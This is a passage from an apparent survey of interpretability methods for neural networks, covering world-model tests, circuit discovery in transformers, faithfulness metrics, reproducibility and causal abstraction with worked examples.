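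A network that assembles a correct board from hundreds of local rules can still have a world model, because the definition does not restrict how $f_1$ computes the board. Late-game shortcuts are a more serious limitation. They affect the output without going through the full board, so the board is not causally complete. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept this limitation and say that when a network meets their definition only approximately, its world model explains only part of its behaviour.

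### Correct routes from an incoherent map

A different approach ignores the activations and tests whether the network's outputs are consistent with a single world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A network recovers such a world if, after any sequence $s$ that leads to a state $q$, it allows exactly the continuations that the world allows:

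$$L^m(s) = L^W(q).$$

Here $L^m(s)$ is the set of continuations in which the network gives every token more than some minimum probability, usually 1%, and $L^W(q)$ is the set of continuations that the rules permit.

A network that always predicts legal next steps meets this criterion, but one that almost always does so may be nowhere near it. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the board, will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Its ignorance becomes apparent only over longer sequences. Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations in two ways:

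- Compression: if two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two sequences lead to different states, the network should allow different continuations where the rules do. Recall is the share of the real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for journeys between taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random routes. The researchers then used a linear probe to test whether the current intersection could be read from the last layer.

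| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new start-destination pairs. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the network allowed the same continuations only 10% of the time.

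Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that best fitted the routes of the network trained on random journeys. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When the researchers added errors to correct routes as often as the network made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors do not explain these features.

The compression test is strict. The researchers sample 30 continuations, and the network fails for that pair of routes if even one continuation is acceptable after the first route but not after the second. The tests also disadvantage a network trained only on shortest routes, since nothing in that training would lead it to give legal detours a probability above 1%. The network trained on random routes is a fairer case, because its training data included many kinds of legal turns. It passed the compression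 test every time when the researchers compared only the next turn, and half the time when they compared full continuations.

Because of this incoherence, the network trained on shortest paths often failed when its turns were changed. When the researchers gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 66%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 6%. The network trained on random routes coped much better, and still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half of its turns with random legal ones.

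Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to the two Othello networks. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, so these behavioural results are consistent with the evidence from its activations. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, although a probe can recover over 90% of the board from its activations. It produced fully legal games, but when the researchers replaced its moves with other legal ones 10% of the time, only about one game in twenty stayed legal.

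One proposed remedy is to train networks to predict several steps ahead. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show that this makes the activations for different routes more similar when the routes lead to the same place. However, this training can also teach the network streets that do not exist. They trained a small linear model on the paths A–C–E and B–D–E. Training it to predict two steps ahead strengthened the connection from A to D, which appeared in no training path, because C and D both lead to E. They report that a penalty tying predictions to the network's own later activations reduces such errors and makes routes more robust.

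### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test how a network adapts to new tasks. The idea is that a network that has learned a world model should use it to generalise from a few examples. For a world with finitely many states, they assign each state a random label, 0 or 1, train the network further on a small labelled dataset $D$, and record its predictions $\hat m_D$ for other inputs. After many repetitions with new labels, they calculate

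$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the state that input $x$ leads to. The first score is high if the network treats inputs with the same state alike, and the second if it treats inputs with different states differently. A network that gives every input the same label has a perfect first score and a second score of zero.

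On Othello, the networks tended to generalise according to the legal next moves rather than the board itself. They tended to give two different boards the same label if both allowed the same moves.

The states of planets are continuous, so Vafa and colleagues used a more general version of the test. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could make similar predictions from the shapes of orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law that gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. This law also applies to problems other than orbits. When the researchers trained the network further to predict the force on a planet, its predictions were poor. They then searched for the formula that best described these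 predictions across many solar systems. The formula bore no resemblance to Newton's law, and it changed depending on which data they used.

Scale alone does not seem to solve the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates the cause, notes that the failure persists in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens.

### Why the two criteria can disagree

The internal criterion concerns how a network produces its outputs. A lookup table for noughts and crosses can perfectly satisfy the behavioural criterion, which concerns only what the outputs are, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not say that the table has a model of the game.

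Conversely, a network can encode its current state and still behave incoherently. The taxi network's activations may encode both the current intersection and traces of the route taken to reach it. If later layers respond to both, two routes to the same place will lead to different predictions. The network may also encode its location correctly but encode the streets leaving it inaccurately. A network with this flaw could still meet the internal definition, which covers states but not the moves between them. The taxi results are therefore strong evidence against relying on probes, but weaker evidence against the full internal criterion, because the researchers did not edit the encoded intersection to see whether the network used it.

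The orbit result can be interpreted differently. A network can predict positions without encoding forces, so this one may not have encoded them. Further training also changes the network's weights, so a poor result could mean that this training failed to use information the network already contained. Vafa and colleagues prefer their test because probes may find many different states in the same activations without showing which one the network uses. Their test is the better guide to whether a network will do well on new tasks, but researchers still have to intervene on the activations to find out what produces its current answers.

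### Tracking objects in stories

Language models learn from text about many worlds, so researchers usually test them on small worlds described in the prompt. For example, if someone puts a key in a drawer and later moves it to a shelf, a reader has to update their idea of where the key is. In 2023, Kim and Schuster reported that models with up to 175 billion weights, trained only on ordinary text, failed at a similar task that required tracking objects in numbered boxes.

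In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) suspected that the artificial format had made the task harder. They wrote short stories in which characters carry objects between places, and asked 48 people and several families of language models where an object ended up. People had 40 seconds to read each story. When they had to type the answer, their accuracy fell from 87.2% for one object that stayed in place to 65.0% for three objects moving between three places. Two models with about 70 billion weights were nearly perfect at every level.

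Much smaller models also did well when the researchers compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect endings. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% with 70 million weights to 89.6% with 12 billion, matching human accuracy at 410 million. Models were also accurate with made-up words and unlikely objects, so they were not just guessing based on where objects are usually kept.

This evidence is only about behaviour. The question was always where an object ended up, so a model might answer correctly for many stories by finding the last place mentioned with that object. To rule this out, researchers would need to test stories where that shortcut fails, or edit the location encoded in the network.

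In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. The probes identified almost perfectly whether a sentence placed one object above, below or beside another. The researchers also report that steering along the corresponding directions affects the model's answers. However, sentences such as "The cup is above the table" state the relation outright. A simple function of the input could find the word "above", so this information does not meet the condition for a learned world model. A better test would use a location that the model has to infer from several sentences.

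### Representations that go unused

A model can also encode a world described in its prompt without using that encoding. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that depended on new patterns they had to learn from the prompt. Open-weight models struggled with the tasks even when their activations encoded the patterns. Leading closed-weight reasoning models were also unreliable.

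*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) studied one of these tasks in more detail. The task uses a grid of 16 squares, each named after a fruit. The prompt lists the fruits visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares, without showing the grid. It then gives pairs of fruits in which the second lies two squares to the right of the first, followed by a new pair for the model to complete.

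Their probe used a linear map to turn the activations for each fruit into coordinates $z$, and then estimated the probability that fruits $u$ and $v$ are neighbours as

$$p_{u,v} = \sigma\big(\beta - \lVert z_u - z_v \rVert^2\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and training sets $\beta$. Fruits with similar coordinates are therefore more likely to count as neighbours. The probe could recover much of the grid, but the models often failed to complete the pair.

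Accuracy improved when the prompt first showed up to 32 solved examples, each with its own walk and a different arrangement of fruits. The probe recovered the grid no better than before, but the directions that encoded it shifted, so a probe trained on prompts with solved examples could not recover the grid from prompts without them. The researchers then removed the grid from the activations and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. In the terms of the definition, the same weights contained the grid in both cases, but the grid had a larger causal role in the answers when the prompt included solved examples.

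The experiment leaves some doubt about whether the model learned the grid. Fruits that follow each other in the walk are always neighbours, so the pattern of which words occur together in the input already reveals much of the grid. Matsutani and colleagues compared the activations with random noise, which does not test whether the activations merely reflect this pattern. An untrained network would be a better baseline, since it would show how much of the grid appears in the activations because of word order alone. Matsutani and colleagues caution that not all of the improvement comes from using the grid. With solved examples, models may also learn shortcuts, such as eliminating some of the possible answers.

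## Finding the circuit that performs a task

Probing and patching can show that the adding network encodes the carry and uses it, but not which components compute the carry from the last digits or how the result reaches the position where the network determines the tens digit. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that performs the task by itself.

### From network to circuit

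We can draw a transformer as a graph whose nodes are its MLPs and attention heads, the units that make up an attention module. At each position in the text, a head gives weights to that position and the earlier ones, and brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. It attends to the positions with high weights. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, where later components can read it, so the graph has an edge from each component to every later one. A circuit is a selection of these edges and the nodes they join (a subgraph) that connects the input to the output.

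The components in a circuit still need input along the edges that the researcher has left out. Researchers supply zeros, average activations or activations from a different prompt, and then measure how well the circuit performs the task.

To find a circuit by hand, researchers usually start at the output and work backwards. In path patching, they replace what one component sends directly to another with what it would have sent on a different prompt. If the output changes a lot, the connection belongs in the circuit, and they next look for the components that feed into the sending component.

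### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used this method on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task was to supply the next word in texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, rather than John, the subject. On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's score was 3.56 higher on average, and a difference of that size makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong name.

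For patching, the researchers used sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, which have no right answer. They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Three of the groups correspond to the steps of a simple procedure, which is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other:

- Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on its position, which signals that the name has occurred before.
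- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) are active at the final word. They pick up this signal and reduce the attention that the name mover heads pay to "John".
- Name mover heads are also active at the final word. They attend mostly to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Previous token heads and induction heads together supply the S-inhibition heads with the same signal by another route. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the right name, which Wang and colleagues suggest may limit the penalty for confident mistakes. The researchers did not expect the last group, eight backup name mover heads. When they ablated all the name movers, the score difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads compensated. McGrath and colleagues later called this kind of compensation the Hydra effect.

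The evidence for these roles is uneven, but it is strong for the name movers. When the researchers calculated what these heads would write if they attended fully to a given name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They skipped some planned checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They also left the MLPs out of the circuit and kept them running throughout, although ablating all the MLPs after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task.

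Knowing the mechanism helped Wang and colleagues predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence of the prompt, the share of wrong choices rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about John, whose name was already repeated, lowered the share to 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

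### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in three ways. Let $F(C)$ be the average score difference between the right and wrong names when only the circuit $C$ runs, and $F(M)$ the same for the whole network $M$. A circuit is faithful if

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. For the 26 heads it was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the network's 3.56.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism, if the network contains two copies and either is enough. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the network to stay alike when the researcher removes the same part $K$ from both. For every $K \subseteq C$,

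$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. With two copies, removing the one in the circuit leaves the circuit with nothing, while the network carries on with the other.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. The differences were small for random subsets and for whole groups of heads. But when they built subsets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's original score. They could not say what most of these subsets had in common. The circuit therefore fails the strict version of the test.

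The whole network passes both tests, since it cannot differ from itself. Minimality rules it out by requiring every node $v$ of the circuit to matter in some situation. There must be a set $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The researcher may choose $K$ because a backup head makes little difference until the name movers are gone. Every head passed, but for some the effect was only about 1% of the network's score. Minimality alone says nothing about whether the circuit can do the task, because it requires only that each part make a difference.

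A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Wang and colleagues left out the backup and negative name movers and found a gap of 0.1 between this circuit and the network, smaller than the 0.46 for the full circuit. By faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would seem better, even though it lacks two of the seven groups. But it failed the completeness test when the researchers removed random subsets or whole groups.

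### Automated search

Searching for a circuit by hand is slow, and a network with 1.4 billion weights can have 80,581 edges. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced the ACDC algorithm, which works backwards from the output and replaces the activations on one edge at a time with those from another prompt. ACDC deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise keeps it. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the network less closely. Barez and colleagues note that the result also depends on the order in which ACDC tests the edges.

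Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effects of all edges at once. For the edge from component $i$ to component $j$, the estimate is

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_{ij}} \cdot \left(h_{ij}^{\text{clean}} - h_{ij}^{\text{corrupt}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the score of interest and the two activations come from the original and the altered prompt. The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line between the two activations, which can be badly wrong. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), the correlation between such estimates and the measured effects of ablating each of the six layers of a small language model was only 0.05. Averaging the rate of change along the path between the activations raised it to 0.98. A variant of edge attribution patching called EAP-IG uses a similar average.

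The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues) compares search methods by the faithfulness of their circuits across several tasks. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that a version of EAP-IG has the best average result on it, but ACDC did far better in their own experiments on a copying task. In the four larger models they tested, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15%. They point out that EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so the edges it selects may not connect. A good average on the benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee a working circuit for a particular task.

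### How scores depend on the ablation

The circuit for choosing names reached 87% of the network's score when Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads with their average activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with other reasonable ablation methods. The score rose substantially when they ablated edges instead of whole heads. It fell when they used activations from individual prompts instead of averages, and fell again when they ablated the heads at every position in the text. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with edges and specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the network did.

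The percentage a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the network's score differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. But if we calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher figures for the same circuit. The percentages also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands. A circuit that matches the network on average may therefore match it poorly on many individual prompts.

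Some of these differences arise because ablation methods remove different information. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes everything it contributes, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only the information about which name it is. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known. One edge carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. The circuit needed this edge when the researchers ablated with zeros, but not when they used activations from another prompt. Three search algorithms that had seemed to make mistakes on this network found the circuit perfectly once the researchers judged them by the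 right kind of ablation.

This answers part of the objection, since scores that measure different things can differ. It doesn't explain the variation between prompts when the ablation stays the same.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such scores with statistical tests that a circuit can pass or fail. Their equivalence test asks whether the circuit and the network are equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the network's, then a circuit passes unless the data contradict

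$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon.$$

Their independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's performance still varies with the original network's. If it does, some relevant information lies outside the circuit. Their minimality test adds random paths to the circuit and measures the effect of removing an edge from one of these paths. An edge of the circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing an edge from a random path.

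One study applied three tests to six circuits. The two circuits that researchers had hard-coded into small transformers passed all three. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the tests for independence and minimality, and one for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only the test for minimality. A circuit for choosing names failed all three, as did one for completing phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

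These standards are demanding. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the network, not by how much, so a circuit that scored 1% below the network on every prompt would fail. The verdict on minimality is compatible with the earlier one, because Wang and colleagues looked for a situation in which each head mattered, whereas Shi and colleagues removed single edges from an otherwise intact circuit, where a backup head may well do nothing. Shi and colleagues stress that the published circuits are far from random. But they could remove 20% of the edges from two of them with little effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every edge was necessary.

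### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether finding different circuits on different inputs means that a network uses different mechanisms. They studied five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers kept the task and prompt format the same and varied only the words, which they sorted into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data. A control condition mixed words in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

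The circuits seemed specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were correct on 92.1% of prompts with common words, while circuits for common words were correct on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. If the added edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly with words from that band.

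| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy. The supposedly specialised edges helped almost as much with other words. Most were also artefacts of the search, since only 1–2% appeared in all three runs for their band. Even two circuits for the same band in the largest model had an overlap of only 0.385, yet circuits from one run worked about as well on prompts from another run as on prompts from their own.

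In every model except the smallest, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' gain over the edges common to all five. The researchers also patched activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the patched-in prompt at least 94% of the time, as it did within a band.

To test whether the method could detect real differences between mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt when they saw one cue and to answer from a memorised table when they saw another. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

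The small advantage that edges had on their own band is harder to dismiss, because it was statistically significant in every model. It disappeared when the researchers ablated with zeros, and they suspect that the original ablation produced it. But the three largest models hardly worked with zeros, which left little performance to compare. The study also covers one family of models and mainly one task, although a smaller experiment on matching verbs to subjects gave similar results. ACDC kept or deleted each edge for all positions at once, so it could have missed bands that use the same edge at different positions.

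### What "the circuit" refers to

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a single circuit found by a search doesn't uniquely identify the mechanism, because many different sets of edges can perform the task. Other researchers have listed every such circuit in tiny networks, and the results of Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the problem persists in language models.

The many circuits may still share one mechanism. In the Pythia models, the heads known to perform copying (previous token heads and induction heads) appeared almost entirely in the edges shared by all conditions. A claim about what these heads do is therefore much safer than a list of edges. The other edges may vary because the network contains several independent routes, or because ACDC deletes interchangeable edges more or less at random. To find out which, researchers would have to ablate several circuits together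 and see whether the behaviour persists until the last one is gone.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that two circuits with identical edges use the same mechanism, when they might compute different things. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues found in 2026 that the same head in the name-choosing circuit can carry different signals when the sentence template changes. To establish whether two prompts use the same mechanism, researchers need to test each circuit on the other's prompts and examine what the components compute.

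The way researchers run a circuit can hide its flaws. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of a circuit made of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points, because it restored connections that the search had deleted. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the selected edges, running the search at least three times and retaining the edges that most runs find.

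### Common standards and reproducibility

Newer methods build circuits from features instead of whole heads and MLPs. Circuit Tracer (Ameisen et al., 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a second network that approximates them using sparse features. It then traces how these features influence one another on a single prompt. These features are easier to interpret, but the circuit describes the approximation and may miss part of what the original model does.

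Such a circuit is difficult to compare with one made of heads, so Barez and colleagues propose a common framework with five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. They argue that a method should do well on all five, because researchers now tend to report the measure that suits their method, on examples where it works. They also worry that this practice rewards explanations for being persuasive. In their assessment, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. A single ACDC circuit from the copying experiments would do well on faithfulness but badly on stability.

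Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, cite two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third study in 2025 found that both were partly right but that their methods were too different to compare the results directly. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can add replications, negative results and criticisms to a paper after publication. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Wang and colleagues' experiment with the extra sentence about Mary gives a small example of such a prediction.

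Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story Is Not the Science*, had an AI agent rerun the code behind 30 pieces of interpretability research. More than 90% failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the claims, methods and results fit together. AI agents had produced 20 of the 30, so these are not failure rates for published papers. The checks were also strict, since a single failure in three runs counted as failing, and many problems were mundane, such as missing software packages.

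In one project, an AI agent looked for a circuit that predicts acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for it. When a second agent reran the work to check it, it found a largely overlapping circuit but a correlation of 0.72, and the difference appeared in all three runs. The original agent had calculated its figure on only some of the examples. Human experts who reviewed the same 30 projects as the checking agent identified 87 failures. The checking agent caught 67 of these and found 51 that the experts had missed, mostly by running the code or testing the findings on new cases.

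## Showing that a network follows a particular algorithm

Finding a circuit shows where a network performs a computation, but not which algorithm it uses. Suppose a search has found three attention heads and two MLPs that can add two-digit numbers correctly by themselves. This circuit might add the digits and carry, or it might round a number up and subtract the difference afterward. Researchers can't distinguish these procedures by measuring faithfulness, because both give the same answers, or by ablating the components, because that would reduce accuracy in either case.

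The two procedures differ in their intermediate quantities, and patching can test for one of these, such as the carry in addition. Causal abstraction extends this test to a whole algorithm. A network follows the algorithm if each intervention on the algorithm's variables has a counterpart in the network with a matching effect.

### Matching interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory. The researcher first writes the algorithm as a causal model, which consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule that computes each variable from others. For example, one rule of the carrying algorithm computes the carry from the two ones digits. An intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, overriding its rule. The network is also a causal model, with its activations as variables and rules that come from its weights.

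The researcher then proposes an alignment map $\tau$. It assigns a set of activations to each variable of the algorithm and translates the values of those activations into a value of the variable. The sets must not overlap, and some activations may belong to no variable. The algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is a causal abstraction of the network $\mathcal{N}$ if

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{A}_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

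for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that the map can translate. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the input and the intervention, then runs the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same values. If two sums produce the same activations but only one of them has a carry, no map can translate those activations correctly, so the condition also requires the information that probes look for.

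In practice, researchers test the condition by patching, which uses only values that the network produces on some input. They choose a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. In the algorithm, they replace the value of a variable $V$ on the base with its value on the source, and in the network they do the same with the activations $Z$ that the map assigns to $V$. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the two outputs agree:

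$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X} \mathbf{1}\Big[\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b)\big) = \mathcal{A}_{V \leftarrow V(s)}\big(\tau(b)\big)\Big].$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the base and the source were always the same input, the patch would change nothing, and the formula would only measure how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Tests in which the base and the source differ are harder to pass. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is right on all four of its possible inputs but fails 6 of 32 patching tests, for an accuracy of 81.25%.

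### An example to check by hand

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, two smiling faces are like two diamonds, and a smiling and a frowning face are like a diamond and a square. Psychologists use the task to test abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations.

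Let each object be 0 or 1. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ is 1 if the first two objects match, and $B_2$ is 1 if the last two match. The answer is "yes" if $B_1$ equals $B_2$.

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand that follows this algorithm. Writing $r(n)$ for the larger of $n$ and 0, its first layer computes

$$h_1 = r(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = r(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = r(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = r(x_4 - x_3).$$

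If the first pair matches, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. The same is true of $h_3$ and $h_4$ for the second pair. The second layer and the output are

$$k_1 = r(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4), \quad k_2 = r(h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2), \quad k_3 = r(h_1 + h_2), \quad k_4 = r(h_3 + h_4),$$

$$y = r(k_1 + k_2 - 0.99\,k_3 - 0.99\,k_4).$$

An output of 0 means "yes", and any output above 0 means "no". The alignment map assigns $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $B_1$, whose value is 1 if $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal, and assigns $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $B_2$ in the same way. It doesn't assign the second layer to any variable.

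For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first layer is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 1, 0, 1). The output is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, so the answer is "no". This is correct, because only the first pair matches.

Any source input that begins with (1, 0) gives $h_1$ and $h_2$ the values 1 and 0. Copying these values into the run on (1, 1, 1, 0) changes the first layer to (1, 0, 1, 0) and the second to (0, 0, 1, 1). The weighted sum is $-1.98$, so the output is 0 and the answer is "yes". The algorithm predicts the same change because the patch sets $B_1$ to 0, which is also the value of $B_2$.

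With 16 inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source for each of $B_1$ and $B_2$. The network passes all 512 tests because its second layer depends only on the sums $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_3 + h_4$.

The score also depends on the map. Suppose a researcher assigns only $h_1$ to $B_1$. This unit is 1 for a pair (1, 0) but 0 for (0, 1), so it misses half of the mismatches. Copying its value from an input that begins with (0, 1) into the run on (1, 1, 1, 0) changes nothing, although the algorithm's output would change to "yes". Only 176 of the 256 tests for $B_1$ (69%) then succeed, even though the network and the algorithm have not changed and the network still answers every question correctly.

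### Distributed alignment search

The hand-built network has separate units for each variable. Training usually produces networks in which the same units help to encode several variables, so copying whole units copies a mixture. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network of two units that checks whether both of its inputs are 1:

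$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2.$$

The network outputs "yes" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). If $h_1$ stood for the first input and $h_2$ for the second, copying $h_1$ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the output to "yes". But the sum after copying is only $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the output stays "no".

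The test fails because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, which mixes them. If the researcher rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and then rotating the activations forward again gives a sum of 1.88, and the answer changes to "yes" as predicted.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such a rotation automatically. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activation vectors for the base and the source, the patched vector is

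$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\,h_b + P_1 R\,h_s\big),$$

where $R$ rotates the vector, $P_1$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and $P_0$ keeps the others. Patching a single direction is the special case in which $P_1$ keeps one coordinate. The search runs the algorithm on many pairs of inputs to get the predicted answers, then adjusts $R$ to make the patched network more likely to give them. The network's own weights do not change.

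Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the same-or-different task, with random vectors as the objects, and it made no errors even on objects that were not in its training data. When they looked for $B_1$ and $B_2$ in the first layer of a version with 16 units, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00, where guessing would give about 0.5. A search over groups of whole units reached only 0.60, and the groups closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. An alternative algorithm that stores the first object's identity until the last step never scored above 0.55.

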